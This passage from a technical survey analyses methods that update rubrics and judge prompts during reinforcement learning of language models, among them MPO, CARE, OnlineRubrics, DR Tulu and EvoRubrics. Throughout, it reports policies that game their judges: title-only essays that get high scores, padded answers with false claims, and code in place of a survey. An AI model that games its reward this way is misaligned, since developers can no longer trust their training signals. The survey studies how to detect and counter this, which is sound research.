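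Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 9,000 prompts for 300 steps. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the model's responses to 300 other prompts with GPT-4.1's. With fixed rubrics, the model's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general anti-hacking criteria before training delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300, and three separate runs gave nearly the same figures.

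The decline under fixed rubrics fits the arithmetic above, but overfitting may also have contributed. The decline began around the time the policy started seeing the same prompts again, after about 94 steps. CARE also repeated the prompts and did not decline, although many of them had new criteria by then. Unlike the fixed-rubric run, CARE drew on GPT-4.1's responses throughout, so its advantage reflects both the updating and the extra information.

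When Li and colleagues left out the reference responses and kept only the search for hacking, two strong models agreed with the judge's decisions in 65.3% of cases, down from 95.2%. The resulting policy scored 77.4 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, while a policy trained with rubrics that stayed fixed scored 81.2.

### A weak judge and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In the cases so far, the rubric's wording was at fault, but a judge can also misapply a sound criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own fixed rubric, and varied only the judge, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models that took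 no part in training. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on about 92% of both.

Every 25 training iterations, the study measured the share of criteria newly counted as met by the training judge since the previous check that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the policy's apparent new gains were not real. The share rose similarly on medical questions for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

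On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. These results suggest that the rising share reflects a real decline in the weak-judge policy, and not just a lack of further improvements that left mostly random changes in the judge's verdicts.

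Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In some cases the response met only part of a compound criterion. In others the judge inferred something the response never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The share of each type hardly changed during training, so the policy evidently wrote more responses of the kinds the judge had misread from the beginning, rather than leading it into new kinds of mistakes.

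With the strong judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. So a judge does not necessarily apply a fixed prompt less accurately as the policy changes. The weak judge's lower agreement on the untrained policy's responses would have given the developer some warning. But a single agreement figure from before training could not have shown that only the weak judge's errors would become more common.

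The training reward didn't show the decline either. Under the weak judge, it was still at or near its highest at the last checkpoint, although the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. It closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and under the weak judge it stopped narrowing partway through training.

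A better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical policy trained under the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. During training, the policy met more criteria of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second, and its responses grew longer and included more false claims. This is the missing-criterion problem from Li and colleagues on a large scale. The link between the rubric weights and these changes is a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues did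 not train with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once, and their panel consists of language models, which may miss the same errors as the judges it checks.

### Learned reward models go out of date too

A learned reward model becomes outdated in the same way, although it has no prompt to rewrite. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data from the starting policy would not solve the problem.

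Let $R_\phi$ be a reward model with parameters $\phi$. Training fits it to pairs of responses, $y_w$ preferred and $y_l$ rejected, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\pi_t}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference, and $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the responses. The comparisons come from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so with unlimited data the procedure finds $\phi_0$, the best parameters for $\pi_0$'s responses. After the first update, however, the reward model has to score responses from a different policy, whose best parameters are $\phi_t$. By definition

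$$\mathcal{L}_t(\phi_0) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_t(\phi_t)$$

In general the two sides are equal only while $\pi_t$ is still $\pi_0$. From the second step of training onwards, the reward model is statistically inconsistent, meaning that its estimate does not approach the right value as the data grow.

The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to match human preferences exactly. If some setting of $\phi$ were right about every possible response, training on unlimited data would find it, and it would stay right for every policy. A limited model gives up accuracy on some responses to be accurate on others, so its best setting depends on the responses it is trained on, just as the best straight line through a curve depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover. Likewise, a rubric with five criteria can't capture everything that makes an essay good, so the best five depend on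 which essays are being judged.

The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose is importance weighting, which reuses the old comparisons but counts each in proportion to how likely the current policy is to produce it. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. This weighting requires no new responses or labels, and Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate approaches the best parameters for the current policy as the dataset grows.

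The weights increase the error when data are limited, because Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. For text, the weights can be very large. If the policy has made each of 50 words in a response 10% more probable, the whole response is 117 times as probable, and a pair of such responses has a weight of nearly 14,000. To keep a few pairs from dominating the rest, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 14,000 into about 1.01. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, although the theory requires retraining after every update.

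Even so, results improved with the corrected version when small models were trained to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model stood in for human raters, and the win rate was how often it preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries. For Pythia 1B, the win rate averaged over three runs was 62.9% for ordinary RLHF with PPO and 73.6% for the corrected version. In a single run with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the preferences, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Total training time rose from 549 to 653 minutes.

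It is unclear how much of this comes from the weighting. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model, they also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came without correcting the reward model. Some of the remaining third may come from retraining itself rather than the weighting, since no run retrained the model with equal weights. Retraining more often gave worse results, and Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because PPO's second network starts afresh each time and needs a while to become accurate.

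A developer could use the same weights to choose again among old candidate rubrics, giving each stored expert rating more weight the more likely the current policy is to write the rated essay. But weighting only helps with kinds of response already in the stored data. If the starting policy never answered a request for a broadcast script with Python code, there is no rated example of this to weight, and the developer has to look at what the current policy writes.

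## Meta Policy Optimization: a judge prompt rewritten during training

In Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), introduced by Kim and colleagues in April 2025, a language model reads samples of the current policy's responses during training and rewrites the judge prompt. Lee and colleagues had earlier considered periodically training a new reward model on the latest policy, but described this as time-consuming. Their direct RLAIF instead uses a prompted judge with fixed weights. MPO does the same, but keeps changing the judge's instructions.

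The model that rewrites the prompt is called the meta-reward model. Kim and colleagues compare the policy to a student, the judge to a junior instructor, and the meta-reward model to a senior instructor who checks the junior's marking. The meta-reward model's prompts use the same roles.

### From a sample of essays to a new rubric

MPO runs ordinary RLAIF with PPO for a fixed number of batches (ten for the essay task), then draws a few examples at random from those batches. For each example, the meta-reward model receives the task description, the writing instruction, the policy's essay, the current rubric, the judge's score and, if the dataset has one, a reference solution. It must assess whether the judge's score is correct without any human ratings of the essays.

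The update has three stages:

1. **Meta-analysis.** The meta-reward model writes a critique of the judge's score for each example. Its instructions ask whether the score is inflated, whether the rubric overlooks anything important and whether the points add up.
2. **Meta-refinement.** It turns each critique into a revised rubric, adding criteria or describing the existing ones in more detail. Each score level gets a description and an example.
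3. **Meta-merging.** It combines the revised rubrics into one, within a word limit. The judge uses the merged rubric until the next update.

In one case, the task was to write an essay arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. The policy instead replied that it was ready and asked for the instruction, and the judge gave this reply 3 out of 5. The meta-analysis concluded that the response deserved 0 for following the task, for content and for argument. The refinement then proposed a criterion worth up to 10 points, with full marks only for essays of the required length and 0 for those far below it.

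The instructions for the three stages are the same for every task, so a developer only has to supply a task description and a simple starting prompt. For essays, the judge's starting prompt was to act as an English instructor, focus on the "discourse" aspect of the text and give a whole-number score from 0 to 5.

MPO adopts whatever prompt the merging stage produces. Unlike GEPA, it doesn't test whether the new prompt is better than the old one, so the quality of the rubric depends on the meta-reward model's judgement.

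The rubrics Kim and colleagues print show some effects of this. In one final essay rubric, the example of a score of 0 is an essay that wrongly calls the cement company Cemex a major sugar producer. The final rubric for summarising legislation lists a rule about provisional ballots among the details a faithful summary includes, although few bills would contain such a rule. Both details evidently came from single examples and survived the merging.

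MPO can also remove earlier repairs. In a run whose judge and meta-reward model both had 32 billion parameters, the last rubric lacks the length requirement from the drug enforcement case, although the rest of that level's description is the same. The policy may no longer have needed the requirement by then, but MPO does not check whether a requirement is still needed before dropping it.

### The theory of finer partitions

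Kim and colleagues describe the intended effect of the updates mathematically. Let $r(s)$ be the true quality of a text $s$. A rubric sorts all possible texts into groups, one for each label $o$ that the judge can give. Together the groups form a partition, so every text belongs to exactly one of them. Let $\mathcal{O}_{o,t}$ be the group with label $o$ after update $t$. Its reward is the average true quality of its members:

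$$R_t(o) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}_{o,t}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{O}_{o,t}} r(s)$$

Each update is supposed to make the partition finer. Every new group must lie entirely inside an old one:

$$\mathcal{O}_{o,t} \subseteq \mathcal{O}_{o',t-1} \quad \text{for some } o'$$

Suppose four essays have true qualities of 6, 7, 8 and 9. A coarse rubric puts them all in one group, so each gets a reward of 7.5 and the policy can't learn which is best. A finer rubric gives the two weaker essays 6.5 and the two stronger ones 8.5. The mean squared difference between reward and true quality falls from 1.25 to 0.25, and it would fall to zero if every essay had its own group. Splitting a group never increases this error, because the error is the variance within the groups.

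This explains reasonably well why a detailed rubric can be better than a coarse one, but not why the detail should be added gradually. The formula weights all texts in a group equally, however likely the current policy is to write them. By this measure, the finest partition is best from the first batch, so a developer who had the final rubric should use it immediately.

The paper's informal reason for waiting is that very detailed feedback on poor responses may be too complex to guide improvement. That is an argument for matching the rubric to the policy, but the experiments don't test it.

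The theory also assumes that each label's reward equals the average true quality of the texts given that label. If the judge consistently overrates padded essays, dividing them into more groups may make their scores more precise but still wrong.

In practice, the updates do not always make the partition finer. In the run with two 32-billion-parameter models, the first update replaced the single score from 0 to 5 with six criteria, each scored from 0 to 5. The fortieth and last rubric has the same six criteria, each still with six levels, now worth 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. Its longer descriptions may help the judge place essays more accurately, but if the judge keeps to the listed levels, the total can take 31 different values under either six-criterion rubric.

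Most of the visible change in that run therefore came after only ten of about 400 batches, when the policy had probably changed little. The meta-reward model could perhaps have written a similar rubric from the untrained policy's essays. Another run ended with a more elaborate rubric of nine criteria worth 125 points in total.

### Results on essays

Kim and colleagues used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as the policy in all experiments because it had room to improve and larger models did not fit in memory during PPO. The judges and meta-reward models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 or 72 billion parameters. Training went through the writing tasks once, in batches of 64, with 40 rubric updates.

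The comparison runs used PPO with the same policy and judges as MPO, but with a fixed judge prompt. One used MPO's starting prompt, and another used an expert prompt, a scoring guide for school essays from a 2012 competition in automated grading. The third used a prompt from AutoPrompt, an optimiser published by Levi, Brosh and Friedmann in 2024 that refines prompts using synthetic borderline cases. Kim and colleagues ran AutoPrompt with GPT-4o and then kept the resulting prompt fixed throughout training, which makes this the comparison between a separate search and MPO's coupled one.

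After training, each policy wrote essays for the test tasks, and GPT-4o chose the better essay in thousands of pairs. The table gives the results as Elo ratings. If one policy's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Both MPO runs in the table used the 72B meta-reward model.

| Judge | MPO | Initial prompt | Expert prompt | AutoPrompt | Untrained policy |
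|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32B** | 1168 | 984 | 1084 | 970 | 794 |
| **72B** | 1244 | 1111 | 706 | 1050 | 889 |

Ratings are only comparable within a row. Each row is a separate contest whose ratings average 1000, so the same untrained policy has two different ratings.

MPO won clearly with both judges. By the formula, its policy would beat AutoPrompt's about three times out of four in either row. It would beat the policy trained with the expert prompt and the 32B judge about 62% of the time.

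But AutoPrompt's prompt was no better for training than the initial prompt. With the 32B judge, their ratings were 14 points apart, about the size of the spread the paper gives for each rating. With the 72B judge, AutoPrompt was 61 points behind. MPO therefore outperformed a search that had not helped, and a search can fail in this way without its prompt being out of date.

AutoPrompt's rubric suggests a reason. Its single paragraph reserves the top score for essays with a memorable voice, exceptional creativity and an engaging narrative. It does not mention evidence or counterarguments, although the task was argumentative writing. MPO's rubrics give points for both.

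The rubric also includes an instruction to correct the judge's earlier tendency to underrate essays with strong imagery. AutoPrompt therefore seems to have compared the judge's scores with some other set of ratings. The paper does not say where those ratings came from, which essays they covered or how many rounds the search ran. It criticises prompt engineering for the manual work involved, but it does not discuss automated prompt optimisation as a field and uses AutoPrompt only as a baseline. The result is evidence against this particular prompt, but it provides little evidence about how well a careful separate search would do.

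### The run that collapsed

The expert prompt gave the best fixed-prompt result with the 32B judge and the worst result of all with the 72B judge. With the 72B judge, the policy often wrote only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and the judge still often gave these responses 4 or 5 out of 5.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the weakness of fixed prompts. But the expert rubric they print ends by limiting a very brief paper of two or three sentences to 2 points. A title alone is shorter than that, so the rubric already had a rule against this behaviour and the judge did not apply it. Oddly, the larger judge made this mistake, while training under the smaller one succeeded.

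The team repeated the run twice, and it failed both times. All three attempts used the same random seed, so they show that the collapse was reproducible, but not how often it would happen with other seeds.

MPO's policies also sometimes produced title-only essays, responses in Chinese and very short responses. According to the paper, MPO identified these problems and corrected them through rubric updates before they became dominant. This is the study's best evidence for intervening during training, because the expert-prompt run and the MPO runs encountered the same kind of hack and only the runs with updates recovered. A rewrite can help here even if the old rubric was sound, because clearer wording may get the judge to apply a rule it had been ignoring.

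### Ethical reasoning, mathematics and summaries

For three other tasks, Kim and colleagues used 32B models as both judge and meta-reward model. Two of the tasks had known answers, so their results don't depend on GPT-4o's preferences.

| | MPO | AutoPrompt | Initial prompt | Untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethical verdicts, accuracy** | 68.60% | 58.68% | 63.79% | 33.80% |
| **MATH problems, accuracy** | 50.38% | 49.29% | 48.77% | 17.90% |
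| **Bill summaries, ROUGE-1** | 48.00 | 45.92 | 45.97 | 41.85 |
| **Bill summaries, ROUGE-2** | 24.96 | 21.98 | 23.57 | 20.83 |
| **Bill summaries, Elo** | 1079 | 1149 | 953 | 819 |

In the ethics task, the policy read a personal story from Reddit, reasoned about it and said whether the person had acted rightly or wrongly. The judge scored only the reasoning and never saw the community's verdict, which Kim and colleagues kept for the test. MPO beat the initial prompt by 4.81 percentage points. It beat AutoPrompt by almost 10, but AutoPrompt again did worse than the initial prompt.

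Accuracy does not measure ethical reasoning well here. The untrained policy scored 33.80% on a two-answer question, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable verdict or favoured the wrong one, so training could raise the score without improving the reasoning. The paper also acknowledges that the dataset has many more stories with one verdict than with the other, so a policy can gain accuracy by favouring the more common one.

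MPO's rubrics may have encouraged such a lean. After the first update, all the sample answers in the rubric ended with the verdict "wrong". After the twentieth and last, they all ended with "right", and so did nearly all the descriptions of score levels. The paper does not report how often each trained policy gave each verdict, so it is unclear whether this affected the result.

The three trained policies had similar accuracy in mathematics. The MATH test had 5,056 problems, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so MPO's lead of 1.09 points over AutoPrompt could easily be chance. The design left little room for a larger effect because, in a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge ignored the reasoning and checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. Rewriting the guidelines could affect only the other half of the rewards.

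MPO kept separate guidelines for 21 groups of problems. But Kim and colleagues suggest that these were still too general, because whether a solution is correct depends on the details of each problem. One of the final prompts refers the judge to "Evaluation Case #1", an example from an update that the judge would not normally see when scoring a new solution.

Summarising US legislation was the only task where AutoPrompt beat MPO on one of the measures. When GPT-4o compared the summaries, the policy trained with AutoPrompt's prompt finished 70 Elo points ahead of MPO's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. It also finished 196 points ahead of the policy trained with the initial prompt, so the separate search had worked well by this measure.

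ROUGE gave the opposite result. It measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. MPO scored highest on all four versions of ROUGE in the paper. AutoPrompt did no better than the initial prompt on ROUGE-1 and worse on ROUGE-2.

Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favour policies trained with rubrics it helped to write, and say this needs further testing. The essay results count somewhat against this, because GPT-4o also helped to write AutoPrompt's essay rubric but still preferred MPO's essays by a wide margin. The bias might still be large enough to decide a closer comparison.

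ROUGE has its own bias. MPO's final rubric gives up to 30 points each for faithfulness and completeness, and it lists details to include, such as the bill's short title, definitions and effective date. A summary that includes them all will probably share more words with the reference, whether or not it reads better. Neither measure can show which summaries are more useful, and the study did not have people evaluate them.

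MPO's lead over AutoPrompt was large on essays and ethics, where the policy trained with AutoPrompt's prompt was no better than the one trained with the initial prompt. The lead was small in mathematics, where AutoPrompt helped a little, and AutoPrompt came out ahead on summaries when GPT-4o judged them. So a separate search was competitive on the tasks where it found a reasonable prompt. With only four tasks this pattern may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to compare MPO with the best fixed prompt available for each task. MPO still beats that prompt on essays, ethics and mathematics, though its leads on essays and ethics are smaller than its leads over AutoPrompt.

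### A better rubric or a timely one

MPO may have done well because its rubrics suited the policy at each stage of training, or because they were simply better than the fixed prompts. Training another policy from the start with MPO's final rubric held fixed would help distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues report no such run.

If the frozen rubric did as well as MPO, MPO's advantage would come from the rubric's content. If it did worse, either the earlier rubrics must have suited the earlier policy better, or changing the rubric must have kept the policy from exploiting any one version. Even if the frozen rubric did as well, that wouldn't show that a separate search could have found it, because the meta-reward model wrote it after reading essays from a policy in training.

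That would take a further run. Before training, the same meta-reward model, with the same instructions, would update the rubric as many times as in MPO, but using only the untrained policy's essays. The rubric would then stay fixed during training. It would differ from MPO's only in the essays used to revise it.

Kim and colleagues report that most of the meaningful changes in the essay rubrics came in the first five to ten updates, with only minor ones after. The judge therefore worked with a nearly stable rubric for at least three quarters of the run, which makes it more plausible that a good fixed rubric could have achieved much of the gain. However, the rubric may have needed further changes that the word limit or the meta-reward model's limitations prevented.

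The closest substitute for the missing control is a prompt that Kim and other colleagues refined by hand over more than 60 PPO runs in earlier work on the same task. They adjusted each version after seeing how the same small policy exploited it, and also brought the judge's scores closer to human ratings. The final prompt requires separate scores for flow, organisation and balance, and lower marks for program code, non-English words and unfinished essays.

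MPO also beat the hand-refined prompt. Using the 72B meta-reward model, MPO scored 1039 to the prompt's 894 with the 32B judge, and 1064 to 1003 with the 72B judge. These leads correspond to winning about 70% and 59% of comparisons. The hand-refined prompt already drew on what trained policies do, so a lack of information about the policy's later behaviour can't explain its lower score.

The prompts differ in content as well as timing, though, so timing may not be the only reason MPO won. The hand-refined prompt concentrates on how an essay is organised, while MPO's rubrics also reward evidence, counterarguments and persuasiveness, and GPT-4o may give these more weight than organisation. Either way, MPO reached its result in one training run, whereas refining the prompt by hand took more than 60.

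### Other differences between the runs

MPO also changed the scale of the reward. The initial prompt allowed up to 5 points, while the final rubrics described above allowed up to 60 and 125. Kim and colleagues trained on the raw scores, without dividing them by each rubric's maximum. They argue that raw scores preserve fine distinctions and make training more sensitive to the reward.

A larger scale also weakens the KL penalty. In the training objective, multiplying $R$ by 12 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by 12. As MPO's rubrics grew, the policy could therefore move further from its starting point, while the run with the initial prompt kept its original scale. This could matter a great deal, since allowing the policy to move further from its starting point accounted for most of the improvement in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues. A run with the initial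 prompt and a correspondingly smaller $\beta$ would show how much of MPO's gain comes from the weaker penalty.

Different models also wrote the prompts. Qwen2.5 wrote MPO's rubrics, and GPT-4o refined AutoPrompt's. The choice of writer matters, because replacing the 32B meta-reward model with the 72B one raised MPO's essay rating by 32 points with the smaller judge and by 52 with the larger. Enlarging the judge added only 12 points with the 32B meta-reward model and 32 with the 72B one, although the paper describes the judge's size as the more important factor. The difference in writers did not necessarily favour MPO. If GPT-4o does prefer essays from models trained on its own rubrics, the comparison was harder for MPO than it looks.

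*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses the same Qwen3-8B weights as both policy and rubric writer, and alternates training between the two roles. All the methods it compares start from the same policy and use the same training data, the same frozen judge and 500 policy updates. These controls make it easier to attribute a difference in results to the method, but separating the effect of the rubrics' content from the effect of their timing would still require a comparison with a frozen copy of the final rubrics.

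Kim and colleagues report spreads of mostly 5 to 20 points for their Elo ratings. These appear to come from rating the same policies five times, which the paper states outright for the summaries, so they measure noise in GPT-4o's comparisons and in the order of the matches. Training the policy again with another seed could change its rating by much more, as the collapsed run suggests. MPO's leads of well over 100 points on essays are large enough to be encouraging, but smaller leads need repeated training runs to confirm them.

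It is also unclear whether the results extend to larger policies. In every experiment, the judge and the meta-reward model were each at least 20 times the size of the policy. A meta-reward model that writes much better essays than the policy can easily detect flaws in the policy's essays. When the policy is as capable as the models that supervise it, the meta-reward model may miss the same flaws as the judge, and rewriting the rubric would then do little to correct them.

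## Other ways to update the judge's criteria from current responses

MPO takes its new criteria from a language model's critique of the judge's scores and adopts each rewritten rubric without testing it. Other methods find new criteria by comparing responses with each other, training a model to write rubrics, trying to cheat the rubric, or looking for habits that a reward model encourages. They also differ in which checks a new criterion must pass before it affects training, and in how much of the reward still comes from people.

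### Comparing responses

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds a remark about solubility that the user doesn't need. The rubric doesn't score this difference, but a reader who sees the responses side by side will notice it.

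The OnlineRubrics method makes such comparisons at every training step. For each query, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control policy, either the model before reinforcement learning or the previous step's policy. A language model, o3-mini, reads each pair together with the existing rubric and turns any difference the rubric doesn't cover into a new weighted criterion. o3-mini may use only what it finds in the responses, not its own knowledge of the topic. A further step removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge then scores the current rollouts on the old and new criteria together. The new criteria are discarded after that step, so the method starts from the original rubric when the query comes up again.

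OnlineRubrics removes duplicates from the new criteria but does not otherwise test them. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues treat the remark about specificity as a strength that the rubric should reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this comparison would reward a false statement.

To motivate the method, they bound the error that an incomplete rubric causes. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric lacks some of them. Let $w_I$ be the weights of the missing criteria, $g_U$ the gradient under the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric. Then

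$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

A response either meets a criterion or doesn't, so the missing part of the reward can't exceed the sum of the missing weights, $\|w_I\|_1$. If the missing criteria are worth 6 points, adding one worth 2 lowers the bound by a third.

This argument for complete rubrics applies equally to criteria that a developer adds before training. The bound leaves out the reason to look for missing criteria during training, which is that the ones that matter depend on what the current policy writes. Adding a criterion that every response meets, or that none meets, would have no more effect than keeping a saturated one.

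Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on general and scientific queries with human-written rubrics. Compared with training on those rubrics alone, OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% on benchmarks that included chat and science questions. It also did better on held-out queries that the judge scored with only the human criteria, so the gain doesn't depend on grading with the new criteria. Using the policy from the previous step as the control worked about as well as using the original model.

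Every rubric keeps its human criteria, so the reward still depends partly on people's judgements. General queries had 10.4 human criteria on average and scientific queries had 18.0, which means o3-mini wrote roughly a third to two fifths of the criteria in use.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *EvoRubrics* when they ran OnlineRubrics as a baseline. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from HealthBench and tested it on the benchmark's hard cases. The model earned 22.48% of the available points before training, 27.75% after training on the fixed physician-written rubrics, and only 8.04% after training with OnlineRubrics. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods scored almost the same, at 38.33% with the fixed rubrics and 37.74% with OnlineRubrics. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the 4B result may be bad luck, but it is still a reason to doubt that adding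 untested criteria is safe.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) is more selective about which criteria it keeps. It trains a deep research agent, a language model that searches the web and scientific papers over several steps and then writes a long answer with citations. Before training, the system searches for documents on each query, and GPT-4.1 uses them to write an initial rubric that applies throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a query, including their search results, and writes up to five more criteria. Some reward strengths or newly found information, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score.

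Shao and colleagues also trained a version with only the initial rubrics. Its final average score across three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than that of the version with added criteria, and the gap widened during training.

The system keeps the added criteria on which the current rollouts' scores vary most. The judge gives each rollout 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. Suppose four rollouts score 0, 0, 1 and 1 on one criterion, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 on a second, and all score 1 on a third. The standard deviations are 0.5, about 0.22 and 0. The system drops the third criterion and ranks the others by standard deviation, keeping the highest up to a fixed limit. It does this after the policy update, so every new criterion affects the reward of the rollouts it came from, even if it is then dropped.

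A large spread makes a criterion useful to GRPO, but it doesn't show that the higher-scoring responses are better, as Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. A criterion that rewarded essays for mentioning a celebrity would pass if half the essays mentioned one. The rule can also remove a penalty because it has worked, since the spread is zero once no rollout in a group shows the bad habit. If the habit returns, GPT-4.1 has to notice it again.

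In a small experiment with a single query, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. They compared a run with a fixed rubric to one with evolving criteria. Both started from the same one-line rubric, which required only that the response mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some responses contained Python code instead of a survey. In the evolving run, the rubric writer added penalties for irrelevant code, and such responses became less frequent than in the fixed-rubric run.

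This shows that the method can react to a fault nobody had anticipated, but it is weak evidence against fixed rubrics in general, because almost any careful rubric for a survey would require more than one citation.

The quality of the initial rubric mattered too. An early checkpoint averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. After 500 more training steps, the average was 54.8 with a single general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote for each query from memory, and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. The difference between the worst and best of these fixed rubrics was about as large as the gain from updating, although the runs differ in length and training data.

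Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps, training had added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. This is encouraging, because the supervising models in MPO's experiments were always at least 20 times the size of the policy. However, the 4.4 points include the effect of the initial rubrics, so it is unclear how much the criteria added by Qwen3-8B contributed.

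DR Tulu, like OnlineRubrics, updates its criteria based on what the policy has already written. Language models write and apply these criteria, so the reward is not tied to human judgements in a comparable way. Human judgements enter mainly through the benchmarks, which use rubrics that people wrote or checked.

### Training a model to write rubrics

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu prompt a language model with fixed weights to write rubrics. EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues, instead trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. Both are the same Qwen3 model with different LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed.

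At each step, the policy writes several answers to a query and the rubric generator writes several rubrics. The judge scores every answer with every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score. The generator's reward for a rubric has four equally weighted parts:

- **Discrimination:** the standard deviation of the answers' scores.
- **Diversity:** how much the criteria differ from one another in meaning.
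- **Alignment:** how closely the rubric resembles the physicians' rubric for the same query.
- **Constructiveness:** how much the policy's answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, after the policy revises them with the generated one.

Suppose one rubric scores two answers 0.9 each, and another scores them 0.8 and 0.4. Each answer's reward is its average score, 0.85 for the first and 0.65 for the second. The first rubric gets no reward for discrimination, and the second gets 0.2. GRPO then updates both adapters. The generator's only input is the query when it writes a rubric, so it can learn about the current policy only through these rewards. Rubrics are not tested before use, so a poor one still affects the policy's update, but the generator becomes less likely to write similar ones.

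The version of EvoRubrics with a frozen generator comes closest to a separate search. Ding and colleagues report that it beat training on the physicians' rubrics but fell short of the full method. On HealthBench's hard cases, the full method scored 36.6%. The versions that lacked one or all of the four rewards, including the frozen one, scored between 29.1% and 34.5%, so training the generator added between 2 and 8 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that the frozen generator beats the physicians' rubrics because it shares the policy's underlying model. It also averages over several rubrics for each answer, which may simply make the reward less noisy.

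The Qwen3-4B results also cover training without the physicians' rubrics, where the generator earned rewards for discrimination, diversity and improvement under its own rubric.

| | HealthBench, hard cases (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | MT-Bench, first turn (1–10) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 22.48 | 56.04 | 7.82 | 47.76 |
| **Fixed physicians' rubrics** | 27.75 | 42.16 | 6.04 | 32.50 |
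| **EvoRubrics** | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.74 | 53.92 |
| **EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics** | 34.00 | 41.70 | 6.55 | 34.47 |

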